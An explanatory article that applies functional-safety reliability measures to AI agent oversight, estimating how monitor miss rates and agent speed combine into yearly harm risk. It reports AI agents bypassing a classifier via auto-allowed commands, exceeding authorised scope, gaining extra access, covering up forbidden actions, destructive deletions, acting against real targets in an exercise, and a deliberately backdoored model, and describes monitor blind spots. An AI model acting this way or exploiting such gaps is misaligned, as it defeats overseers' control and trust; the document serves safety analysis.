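# How the risk of oversight failure accumulates when AI agents act far faster than their human overseers

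## Safety functions, demands and the two ways of measuring their reliability

An AI agent is a program, typically built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or paying invoices. Organisations that use agents can have a person approve each action or read the log afterwards, and a second program may monitor the actions and block any that look harmful. An overseer, meaning any such person or program, will miss some of what it should catch. The total harm from these misses over a year depends on how good the overseer is and how often the agent does something dangerous.

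If an agent attempts one dangerous action a year, an overseer that misses one in ten lets one through about every ten years, which many organisations would accept. If the agent attempts one every working hour, or about 2,000 a year, the same overseer lets through about 200 a year. To work out their risk, organisations therefore need to multiply the miss rate per action by the number of dangerous actions the agent attempts.

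Engineers who protect chemical plants and machinery have dealt with the same problem for decades. Their discipline, functional safety, has terms for describing it and two ways to measure a safeguard's reliability: the probability that it fails each time it is needed, and how often it fails per hour.

### The emergency shutdown valve

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes international standards for electrical technology. Its basic guide to functional safety (IEC, 2004) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage to health, and functional safety as the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. A heat sensor that cuts the power to a motor before the windings overheat is an example of functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because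 it does not have to respond to an input.

An emergency shutdown valve illustrates the remaining terms. A riser is the pipe that brings oil or gas up from a seabed pipeline to an offshore platform. An open riser could keep feeding a fire on the platform, so British regulations require a shutdown valve in every riser of 40 mm or more on a major-hazard pipeline. The hazard is the uncontrolled release of fuel. The safety function, the action that prevents this hazard, is to close the riser when an emergency signal arrives. Each emergency that requires the valve to close is a demand.

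A dangerous failure is one that would stop the function from working when a demand comes. A shutdown valve that closes can still fail dangerously. Goff (2016), in *Learning from the Causes of Failures of Offshore Riser Emergency Shutdown Valves*, counted valves that leaked too much once shut and valves that took longer to close than the operator's limit, which was most often 60 seconds. A valve can also close when there is no emergency. The operator then loses production, but engineers class this as a safe failure.

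Such a valve stays open nearly all the time, so if corrosion seizes it, the platform keeps running as before and nobody knows. Engineers call this an undetected dangerous failure, or latent fault. Only an attempt to close the valve will reveal it, so operators carry out such an attempt, called a proof test, at fixed intervals and repair any fault they find. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains that the chance that a latent fault is present grows with time until someone reveals the fault and repairs it.

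The arithmetic is short. Suppose latent faults arise at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour and crews test every $\tau$ hours. Just after a test the chance of a fault is zero; just before the next one it is about $\lambda\tau$, so long as that number is small. The average over the interval is

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{\lambda\tau}{2}$$

and this is the average probability of failure on demand, or PFD: the chance that an emergency arriving at a random moment finds the safeguard broken. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, work through a case with a sensor, a logic unit and a valve whose rates of undetected dangerous failure add up to about 4 in a million per hour. To hold the average PFD at 0.005, the operator has to test every 2,439 hours, or between three and four times a year.

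Real valves do roughly this well. Goff estimated that British operators ran about 5,500 tests over seven years and that 68 failed, a rate of 1.2%. The Norwegian average for 2002 to 2013 was 2.0%. The British figure is probably too low, since operators' replies covered only 117 of the 179 incidents on record. If valves are tested twice a year and faults occur at a steady rate, a 1.2% test failure rate implies an average PFD of about 0.006. Real demands revealed about a third of the failures in Goff's survey, and tests revealed most of the others.

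HSE warns that some failure modes have no direct test and that testing destroys some components, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions. A PFD calculated by assuming that tests find every failure is therefore too low.

### IEC 61508 and its two tables

IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety in electrical and computer-based systems, grew out of unease about computers. In the 1970s, designers of protective systems concentrated on random hardware failures, which come from wear (IEC, 2022). Programmable controllers brought many more systematic failures, which come from built-in mistakes such as a wrong specification, a software error or a bad modification. Concerns about programmable safety systems included poor installation work, documents that did not match the plant and staff competence (ILO Encyclopaedia, 2011). Britain's HSE published guidelines in 1987,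 and a German draft standard followed. Readers of the HSE guidelines wanted a standard that any industry could use (Brazendale, 1995), and the IEC began work on one under the draft number 1508.

The first edition appeared in parts between 1998 and 2000. The second was published in 2010 and is still in force. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to the catalogue entry for IEC (2026). An industry group expects publication in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

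Under the standard, a designer must specify what each safety function does and how reliably it must do it. The IEC guide gives the example of a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The safety function is to cut power to the motor and brake the blade to a stop within one second when an operator lifts the cover by 5 mm or more. The designer then assigns the function a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four bands of reliability from SIL 1 (the weakest) to SIL 4 (the strongest). The function in this example needs SIL 2. It would need a higher level if the possible injury were worse or if workers lifted the cover more often.

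How an engineer measures the level depends on the function's mode of operation. Demands come at most once a year in low-demand mode and more often in high-demand mode. In continuous mode, the function keeps the equipment in a safe state as part of normal running, so there are no separate demands. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, which reproduces an IEC text, gives anti-lock brakes as an example of a demand-mode function and fly-by-wire aircraft control as an example of a continuous one. A latent fault in anti-lock brakes does no harm until the driver needs them, but a dangerous failure of fly-by-wire control creates an immediate hazard unless another safeguard prevents it.

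A probability per demand therefore suits a safeguard that is rarely needed, while a frequency of failure suits one that operates continuously. According to the certification company Intertek (2026), engineers assess low-demand functions by average PFD, and high-demand and continuous functions by the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH). The standard has a table for each measure. Carrone (2016) sets the two tables side by side in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, and the last column here adds the factor by which a low-demand function reduces risk (1/PFD).

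| SIL | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD) | High demand or continuous: average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) | Risk reduction factor, low demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 100 to 1,000 |
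| 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 10 to 100 |

The risk reduction factor is the easiest measure to picture. In an example from IEC's overview, an unprotected hazard kills one person about every 10 years. A SIL 1 function with a factor of 80 reduces that to one death in about 800 years.

The two middle columns look far apart, but they describe the same risk at one demand a year. The link between them is a multiplication that Lundteigen and colleagues use to set targets for a single safeguard:

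$$\text{dangerous events per hour} = \text{demands per hour} \times \text{PFD}$$

A year has 8,760 hours, which engineers round to $10^4$, so one demand a year is about $10^{-4}$ demands per hour. Multiplying the upper limit for SIL 1 in the PFD column, $10^{-1}$, by this rate gives $10^{-5}$ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 1 in the PFH column. The other boundaries convert in the same way, down to the lower limit for SIL 4, which goes from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-9}$ per hour.

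Carrone describes the continuous-mode targets as more demanding by a factor of $10^4$. At one demand a year, this factor reflects only a change of units. When demands arrive hourly, the requirement really is that much stricter, because the PFD has to be as small as the PFH. The requirement already starts to rise at much lower demand rates, as Lundteigen and colleagues show with a function that needs SIL 2 at two demands a year and SIL 3 at twenty.

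The draft third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) sets a lower limit on both scales. No single system may have a target below $10^{-5}$ per demand or $10^{-9}$ per hour, which the draft treats as the best that fairly complex systems can achieve at present. The draft also acknowledges that nobody can, in general, put a probability on systematic failures, but it lets a builder who meets all the requirements for design, testing and management claim the target for the function anyway. Carrone argues that software does not wear out, that all its faults are systematic, and that no one can derive its reliability from component failure rates. Systematic faults matter in practice. In an HSE study of 34 control-system incidents, which the IEC overview cites, more than 60% of the failures were already in the system before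 it entered service, and bad specifications alone accounted for 44%.

### From plants to AI agents

Most of these terms carry over to AI oversight without strain.

| Term | Shutdown valve | AI agent and overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Fuel feeding a platform fire | Lost data, leaked secrets, misdirected payments |
| Safety function | Close the riser in time | Stop a dangerous action before it does harm |
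| Demand | An emergency that requires closure | One dangerous action, meaning one that would cause harm if nothing stopped it |
| Dangerous failure | The valve sticks, leaks or closes late | The overseer overlooks the action, approves it or reacts too late |
| Safe failure | The valve closes with no emergency | The overseer blocks a harmless action |
| Latent fault | A seized valve nobody has noticed | A type of action the monitor never flags, or an alert that reaches no one |
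| Proof test | A scheduled closure | A planted dangerous action, to see whether the overseer catches it |
| Probability of failure on demand | The chance that an emergency finds the valve broken | The miss probability, $q$ |

A human reviewer fits the scheme, because the IEC guide counts a human operator's critical actions as part of the safety system. The 2025 draft still includes people, though it does not cover human factors in detail. The standard also allows designers to use it where the main damage would be economic rather than physical.

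*SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) distinguishes preventive functions, which act before the hazardous event, from mitigation functions, which limit the damage afterwards. An overseer who must approve a command before it runs performs a preventive function, while one who reads the log an hour later and restores a deleted file performs a mitigation function. For some actions, such as publishing a password, a later review may do little to limit the damage.

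The analogy between a plant's safety system and an AI overseer is loose in several places, most of all because the overseer has to use judgement. On a plant, a demand is a condition that engineers have defined in advance, such as a pressure above a set point, and a sensor detects it. There is no equivalent reading that shows whether an AI action is dangerous. Deleting a directory may be routine or disastrous, depending on what is in it, and the overseer has to work out which. So $q$ covers failures to recognise a demand as well as failures to act on one, and it will differ between types of action. An overseer with an average $q$ of 0.1 may miss nearly every subtle mistake while catching all the crude ones.

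Jahanian points out that multiplying an event's frequency by the failure probabilities of the safeguards works only if the safeguards are independent of the events that call on them. A seized valve does not make the pressure in a riser rise. An AI agent, however, selects its actions, and its training or a malicious user can steer it towards those its overseer tends to pass. The average $q$ then understates the risk, possibly by a lot. Functional safety offers limited help. The IEC guide leaves precautions against deliberate tampering outside the standard, and the 2025 draft requires analysts to consider malevolent acts when they list hazards but refers them elsewhere for remedies.

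The formula $\lambda\tau/2$ describes parts, such as valves, that work until they break, and overseers rarely fail that way either. A monitor's blind spot is present from installation, and a proof test will find it only if someone thinks to plant that type of action. People's performance varies by the hour with fatigue and workload, and a night's sleep may restore it. An overseer's miss can also stay hidden after the event. When a shutdown valve fails in an emergency, the crew learns of it quickly, but when an overseer misses a leaked credential, the leak may not cause visible trouble for months.

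The 2025 draft sorts AI software into three technology classes, ranging from techniques that existing safety standards can handle (class I) to techniques they cannot (class III). It covers class I outright and class II with extra requirements from a companion specification. For class III, it extends integrity levels only to the hardware that runs the software. A monitor based on a large language model would probably be closer to class III than to class I. The tables can still be used to judge a monitor's measured miss probability, but a value in the SIL 2 band would not by itself make the monitor a SIL 2 system. The overseer that misses one action in ten does not reach even SIL 1, which requires a PFD below 0.1.

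AI agents differ from gas platforms mainly in the pace of demands. Let the speedup, $s$, be how many times as many actions an AI system takes per calendar hour as a person doing the same work. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent working at human pace ($s = 1$) takes 50 actions an hour for 2,000 hours a year, or 100,000 actions. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, there are 10 demands a year, already too many for low-demand mode. With $q = 0.1$, the overseer misses one of them a year on average. If one miss in 1,000 causes serious harm, the operator can expect such harm about once in 1,000 years.

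If the agent runs 100 times faster and nothing else changes, it takes 10 million actions a year and makes 1,000 demands, nearly three a day. The overseer misses 100 of them, and the expected interval between serious harms shrinks from 1,000 years to 10. This assumes $q$ stays at 0.1, which is optimistic if the same person must read 100 times as much in the same working day.

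## Deciding which AI actions count as demands and how many there are

The hypothetical agent that takes 50 actions an hour makes 10 demands a year only if one action in 10,000 is dangerous. An organisation that wants a figure for its own agents has to decide what counts as a dangerous action and then estimate how often the agents attempt one.

### From a harm to a list of demands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method engineers use to find hazards in complex systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes its first step as naming the losses people want to prevent and the hazards, which are the system states that can lead to those losses.

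The same order works for counting demands. Suppose a company lets a coding agent work in its shared repositories and wants to prevent the permanent loss of colleagues' work. The safety function is to stop any unauthorised deletion before it runs, and each attempted unauthorised deletion is a demand. Deleting a temporary file is not a demand. Leaking a password calls on a different safety function, so it needs its own count.

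The text of a command is rarely enough to decide whether an action counts as a demand. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a repository). The agent deleted branches on the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The same command would have been harmless if the user had asked the agent to delete the shared branches. A usable definition of a demand therefore has to cover both what the action does and what the user authorised.

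Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it oversteps while trying to help, it misjudges what an action will affect, someone hijacks it with instructions planted in a file or web page, or it pursues a goal of its own. The action counts as a demand whatever the cause, because the safety function has to stop it. But the cause does affect how reliable an estimate of the number of demands is. The number of hijacking attempts depends on attackers and can rise suddenly, while the number of honest mistakes probably depends on the amount and type of work.

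The company also has to define what counts as one action, because an agent can join five commands into one line or write a script and then run it. Anthropic's automated checker treats a joined line as one action and evaluates a script by what it will do when it runs. The company can choose a different definition, but it must use the same one for the number of actions, the dangerous fraction and the miss probability.

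### The demand rate and the parts of speedup

With those choices made, the number of demands per year, $D$, is

$$D = A \times s \times f$$

where $A$ is the number of actions per year at human pace, $s$ is the speedup and $f$ is the dangerous fraction. The product $A \times s$ is the action rate, which says little about risk by itself. An agent that reads 10,000 files an hour may make fewer demands than one that sends ten payments.

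When some types of action are much more likely to be dangerous than others, it is better to count the demands from each type separately and add the results. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a year. Of these, 99,000 are file reads and small edits, of which one in a million is dangerous, and 1,000 are commands on shared servers, of which one in 100 is dangerous. The total is about 10 demands a year, as before, but nearly all of them come from the server commands, which make up 1% of the actions.

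Speedup has three parts, which multiply:

$$s = v \times c \times h$$

Here $v$ is how many times faster one copy of the agent acts than a person, $c$ is the number of copies running at once, and $h$ is the agent's yearly running hours divided by a person's 2,000 working hours. An agent that never stops runs for 8,760 hours a year, so $h$ cannot exceed about 4.4. Running day and night, 23 copies that are each ten times as fast as a person are enough for a thousandfold speedup.

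The largest fleets that developers have described are far bigger than that. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on the order of 10,000 agents worked at once to solve this problem in fluid mathematics, finishing about 88 hours after the first agents started. If the group was at full size throughout, that is about 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years. In Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), about 950 agents searched DNA data for 21 hours, which comes to about ten working years. An engineer on the FastRender browser project told the programmer Simon Willison that about 2,000 agents had run together for a week, making thousands of commits (saved sets of code changes) an hour.

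These reports give $c$ but not $v$, because none of them includes a count of actions. OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages, about three per agent-hour, and produced roughly 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that models write), or about 148,000 per agent-hour. Neither number shows how many commands they ran. At 50 actions per agent-hour, the fleet would have taken 44 million actions in under four days. If one in 10,000 of those were dangerous, it would have made 4,400 demands. The true number may have been much lower, since OpenAI isolated and monitored the agents.

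A fleet that runs in bursts also has two speedups, a yearly average and a peak. If 10,000 copies run at human pace for 88 hours and do nothing else all year, the yearly average is 440, which is the value to use for $D$. The peak of 10,000 matters for whoever has to respond while the fleet is running.

Speedup also depends on oversight. An agent that waits for approval at every step can go no faster than the person approving, so $s$ tends to rise as people approve fewer steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence of this. New users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had not simply stopped watching. The median uninterrupted stretch of work lasted about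 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

### Sorting actions before anyone checks them

No organisation can examine every action of a fast agent with equal care, so most will sort actions first and examine only some. Claude Code's auto mode does this in three tiers. A language model classifier decides whether to approve actions in place of the user, but most actions never reach it.

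| Tier | Actions | Check before the action runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, other tools that cannot change anything, and whatever the user has chosen always to allow | None |
| 2 | Creating and editing files inside the project | None, though users can review the edits through version control |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and files elsewhere on the machine | The classifier allows or blocks the action |

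A demand that is sorted wrongly never reaches the classifier, so auto mode drops broad permissions users set up earlier, such as one to run any shell command. Anthropic says that if these permissions stayed in place, "the commands most capable of causing damage" would bypass the classifier. The company concedes that any list of such permissions will be incomplete.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview gives an example of what can slip through. When a bug stopped most shell commands from working, the model sometimes used an automatically allowed command that indirectly let it run any code. Tier 2 has a similar weakness in principle, because an edit to a project file could do nothing until a server runs the file.

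If a share $u$ of dangerous actions lands in the unchecked tiers, and the overseer misses a fraction $q$ of the rest, the overall miss probability is

$$q_{\text{total}} = u + (1-u)\,q$$

With $u = 0.05$ and $q = 0.1$, this comes to 0.145. Even a flawless overseer would leave 5% of dangerous actions unstopped, and its records would show no misses. Only sampling the unchecked tiers can reveal the problem.

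Sorting actions into tiers also changes the denominator of the fraction that are dangerous. If one in 10,000 actions is dangerous overall, and tier 3 holds a tenth of all actions and every dangerous one, then one in 1,000 tier 3 actions is dangerous. Multiplying that higher fraction by the agent's total actions would overstate the number of demands tenfold.

### Published frequencies of unwanted actions

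Anthropic's autonomy study gives a rough idea of how large $f$ is in practice. Of 998,481 randomly sampled tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent), 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 100,000 actions a year would take 800 irreversible ones. Most of those would be harmless, since the category includes things like sending an email to a customer. If all ten of the hypothetical agent's dangerous actions were irreversible, they would make up one in 80 of these. Claude classified each call in isolation, so the figure leaves out harm that builds up over several steps.

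Figures on how often agents do plainly unwanted things are scarcer, and nearly all come from developers and government testers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview system card gives rates from an automated monitor that reviewed the company's internal use after the fact, and separate rates from the model's training. It also gives a rate for cover-ups, with a warning that they may be more common in other settings. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of the card, lists results from tests that Anthropic built to provoke destructive actions. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran in July 2026, in which some agents acted against real people and organisations.

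| Unwanted behaviour | Frequency | Counted per | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round a restriction | Under 0.01% | Completion (one model output) | Internal use |
| Clear dishonesty | Under 0.0002% | Completion | Internal use |
| Unauthorised data transfer | Under 0.0002% | Completion | Internal use |
| Clear cover-up of a forbidden action | Under 0.0001% | Claude Code transcript | Internal use |
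| Trying to get round network limits | About 0.05% | Training episode | Training |
| Gaining extra access when blocked | About 0.2% | Training episode | Training |
| Destructive action | 0.8% | Test | Simulated production system |
| Destructive action | 18–25% | Test | Resuming a transcript prepared by the testers |
| Unsanctioned action on the live internet | 8% (10 of 122) | Run | AISI cybersecurity exercise |

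Every row except the last covers Mythos Preview, including pre-release versions. For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again reports that a group of unwanted actions aimed at finishing the user's task occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

The rows are hard to compare because their denominators differ so much. A training episode or a test run can contain many completions. If an episode had 100 completions, each with a 0.01% chance of an unwanted action, about 1% of episodes would contain at least one unwanted action. An episode rate of 0.2% could therefore mean a lower rate per completion than the rate in the table's first row.

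The internal-use rates also count only what the monitor found and reported. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the monitor checks only a sample of some kinds of traffic and does not cover training or most evaluations. It flags about 1% of the traffic it checks. A second stage then discards 95% of one monitor's flags, and researchers review around 50 cases a week. In two incidents the model inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the second stage concentrates on signs of more serious threats. If a pipeline covers 80% of an agent's activity and alerts someone to half of the dangerous actions in that 80%, the true rate is 2.5 times the reported one.

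A company that uses these rates should also check which harms they cover. The threat model behind the *Alignment Risk Update* excludes honest mistakes, which may be the main worry for a firm whose agent handles invoices.

### Why a test rate cannot stand for ordinary work

For what is nominally the same model, the rates for destructive or rule-breaking actions run from under 0.01% to 25%. Part of the gap comes from differences in behaviour and denominator, but much of it probably comes from the tests themselves, which put the model in situations where it is likely to go wrong. The dangerous fraction in ordinary work depends on how often such situations arise as well as on what the agent does in them:

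$$f = \sum_k p_k \, d_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of actions taken in situation $k$ and $d_k$ is the chance that an action there is dangerous. A provoked test measures one $d_k$. If that is 20%, but the situation accounts for only one action in 100,000, it adds two in a million to $f$.

AISI's exercise shows how much the conditions matter. Testers gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem unsolvable within the intended scope. Some agents with correct instructions also went beyond that scope, so the mistake cannot be the whole explanation. The mix of models mattered too, since the ten affected runs were nine of the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents also found and reused accounts and files that earlier ones had left behind,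 so the 122 runs were not independent trials. AISI does not claim to know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

Rates from ordinary work can mislead in the other direction. Anthropic acknowledges that internal use is less varied and less hostile than a good set of tests. To illustrate the danger, it trained a model to plant bugs only after several sessions with the same memory file. A pre-release audit missed the flaw, and normal internal use would not have triggered it, though Anthropic's monitoring did detect the behaviour. Normal use could have started triggering the flaw as soon as agents were given a new tool. When an organisation gives its agents such a tool, it can estimate $p_k$ from how often they use it and take $d_k$ from a test, which is better than putting test results straight into the formula.

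### The running example at a thousandfold speedup

None of this evidence determines $f$ for a particular agent. The value used here, one in 10,000, is a plausible assumption. It happens to equal Anthropic's upper limit for attempts to get round restrictions, but many of those attempts were ineffective, and the limit leaves out other kinds of dangerous action.

Under this assumption, a thousandfold speedup raises the agent's demands from 10 to 10,000 a year, out of 100 million actions. That is one every 53 minutes, day and night. The table shows how the count changes with the assumption.

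| Dangerous fraction | Demands a year at human pace | At 100 times the pace | At 1,000 times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| **1 in 10,000** | **10** | **1,000** | **10,000** |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |

Making the agent a hundred times safer per action only offsets a hundredfold speedup. If one action in a million is dangerous, the human-paced agent makes a demand once in ten years, well within low-demand mode, but at a thousandfold speedup it makes about two a week. The table also assumes that $f$ stays the same as $s$ grows. Copies of one model may well repeat the same mistake when they meet the same obstacle, and demands would then arrive in clusters.

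### Harm without a dangerous action

Many safety engineers would object that the approach looks for a bad action where there may not be one, because harm can come from how parts of a system interact even when each part works as designed. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), from the University of Oxford, SaferAI and elsewhere, make this argument in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They study a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents, and are most concerned that people could lose control of the company's code and infrastructure.

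One of their methods, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), treats the company as a set of linked activities. Developers assign work, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers and automated checks decide what to merge, and a monitor examines sessions afterwards. The analyst then asks what happens if every activity stays within its acceptable range but several are at the poor end of that range at the same time.

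The researchers found four ways for control to weaken. In the first, staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that never catch anything, and leave review requirements unchanged as the volume of code grows. Each decision is reasonable but reduces the safety margin. Control can also weaken overnight, when the company installs a new model but keeps a monitor tuned to the old one. Over months, the agent's code and tests become the standard by which reviewers judge its later work, so any consistent blind spot ends up in the tests. Finally, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside its code tends to check that the two match, and may never form an independent view of the code.

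With gradual drift, someone searching the logs for dangerous actions might find none. The formula would then give $D = 0$ even as the company was losing its ability to reverse its agents' actions. The other patterns undermine the assumption that $f$ and $q$ are constants. A new model can change both in a day, and tired or anchored reviewers raise $q$ without any event to mark the change.

Carlucci and colleagues considered a quantitative model but decided against it because there is no established way to break loss of control into steps with probabilities, no catastrophic case to learn from, and no mature test of what models are inclined to do. These are good reasons not to quantify the risk of a catastrophe, but they apply much less to deleted files, leaked credentials and mistaken payments, where a company can have thousands of logged actions and some incidents of its own. The researchers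 leave the ranking of hazards to staff at a developer who have incident histories and monitoring data.

They worked from descriptions of how controls should operate and did not confirm that any of the four patterns occurs in practice. FRAM assumes that everyone involved is doing their best, so it does not cover an agent that is trying to evade its overseers.

Even so, the analysis can add demands that a search through individual actions would miss. For instance, installing a new model is a demand on a separate safety function, because someone must retune the monitor before the model starts work. A quarter's permission exceptions can together be another demand if a reviewer has to judge their combined effect. The study also recommends that companies track monitoring coverage, the volume of agent-written code relative to reviewers' capacity, and the number and age of exceptions. When any of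 these gets worse, the company should estimate $f$ and $q$ again.

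## Turning a failure probability per action into a risk per year

The overseer misses 1,000 of the 10,000 demands that the hypothetical agent makes each year at a thousandfold speedup, and on average one of those misses causes serious harm. Some years would have no serious harms and others two or three. If a single one could put the company out of business, its owners need to know the chance of at least one in a given year.

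### From one action to a year of actions

Let $p$ be the chance that one action ends in serious harm. For that to happen, the action has to be dangerous, the overseer has to miss it, and the miss has to do serious damage:

$$p = f \times q \times g$$

Here $f$ is the dangerous fraction, $q$ is the miss probability and $g$ is the share of misses that cause serious harm. In the example, $p$ is 1/10,000 × 1/10 × 1/1,000, or one in 100 million ($10^{-8}$).

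The chance that one action does no serious harm is $1-p$. If each action's outcome is independent of the others, the chance that $N$ actions all pass without serious harm is $(1-p)^N$. The chance of at least one serious harm is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-Np}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718 and $Np$ is the expected number of serious harms. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of $1-p$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. The exponent is off by about $Np^2/2$, so the two versions agree as long as that quantity is far below 1. For 100 million actions at $p = 10^{-8}$, it is 5 in a billion. Güdemann and Ortmeier (2010), in *Probabilistic Model-Based Safety Analysis*, use the same approximation for a component that fails about once in 100 hours, modelled in one-second steps. After 100 hours the chance of failure is 63.2%, and the two versions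 differ by about 5 in 10 million. The approximation breaks down when $p$ is large. Two actions that each have a 50% chance of causing harm give 75% by the exact formula and 63% by the approximate one.

| Speedup | Actions a year | Expected serious harms a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1 million | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
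| 1,000 | 100 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1 billion | 10 | 99.995% |

When the expected number of harms per year is below about 0.1, the chance of at least one is almost equal to it, so acting ten times as fast multiplies the risk by about ten. Above that, the chance rises more slowly because it cannot exceed 100%.

An analyst can also count demands instead of actions. The human-paced agent makes 10 demands a year, each with a chance $q \times g$, or one in 10,000, of ending in serious harm, so the annual risk is again 0.1%. Mixing the two counts by applying the chance per demand to all 100,000 actions would overstate the expected number of harms by a factor of 10,000.

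Real actions do not all carry the same risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, handle this by giving each query to a model its own probability $p_i$:

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)$$

When every $p_i$ is small, only their sum matters, so the average is enough to calculate the risk. But the average is hard to measure if a few actions account for most of the risk. Suppose one action in 10 million has a 10% chance of causing serious harm and the rest have none. The average is still $10^{-8}$. A trial of 10,000 actions has only one chance in 1,000 of including a risky one, but a year at a thousandfold speedup would include about ten, with a 65% chance of at least one serious harm. Jones and colleagues note that developers typically test models on hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.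 *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same kind of formula to forecast the chance that a batch of new queries will include at least one above a chosen level of risk.

The independence assumption is also doubtful, because one error by an agent often leads to another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of the gap. When misses come in clusters, the expected number of harms is still $Np$ if $p$ is the correct average, but the chance of at least one harm is no longer $1-e^{-Np}$.

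### What a given speedup requires

An operator who has decided on the largest yearly chance of serious harm to accept, $R$, can turn the formula round:

$$p = \frac{-\ln(1-R)}{N} \approx \frac{R}{N}$$

The second form holds when $R$ is small. Since $N$ grows in proportion to speed, keeping $R$ constant requires a tenfold lower $p$ for every tenfold speedup. In the example, keeping the yearly chance at 0.1% requires $p$ to fall from $10^{-8}$ at human pace to $10^{-9}$ at ten times that pace and $10^{-11}$, or one in 100 billion, at a thousand times.

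Reducing any one of the three factors reduces the risk by the same proportion. If the whole thousandfold reduction must come from the overseer, $q$ has to fall from 0.1 to 0.0001, the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. If the operator can improve all three factors, a tenfold reduction in each is enough. One action in 100,000 would then be dangerous, the overseer would miss one demand in 100, and one miss in 10,000 would cause serious harm.

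The chance of some harms grows faster than the number of actions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) analyses tasks that an agent completes by passing $k$ milestones, such as the stages of setting up its own infrastructure. Each attempt at a milestone succeeds with probability $m$. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the chance of finishing within $B$ attempts is about $Bm^k$. If the agent keeps its progress, the chance is about $(Bm)^k/k!$. With three milestones and $m$ at one in 10,000, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 raises the chance tenfold for an agent that starts over after each failure, but about a thousandfold, from one in 6 million to one in 6,000, for an agent that keeps its progress.

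In the British government's cybersecurity exercise, some agents built on earlier agents' progress by reusing accounts and files they had left behind. When harm can result from accumulated progress like this, the average $p$ per action rises with the number of actions, so a value measured at human pace will be too low for a fast fleet. Clearing out leftover accounts and files between runs would force agents to start again and bring the risk closer to the slower-growing case.

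Civil aviation has had to make each flight safer to offset growing traffic. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) warned that the number of accidents would grow with traffic unless the accident rate fell. It cited a Boeing projection that, without such a fall, an airliner would crash somewhere almost every week by 2015. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000), from the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that fatal commercial accidents in the United States could rise from 6 a year to 9 by 2007 if the rate stayed the same. The commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years. The rate fell by about 65%, according to Arkansas Online (2007).

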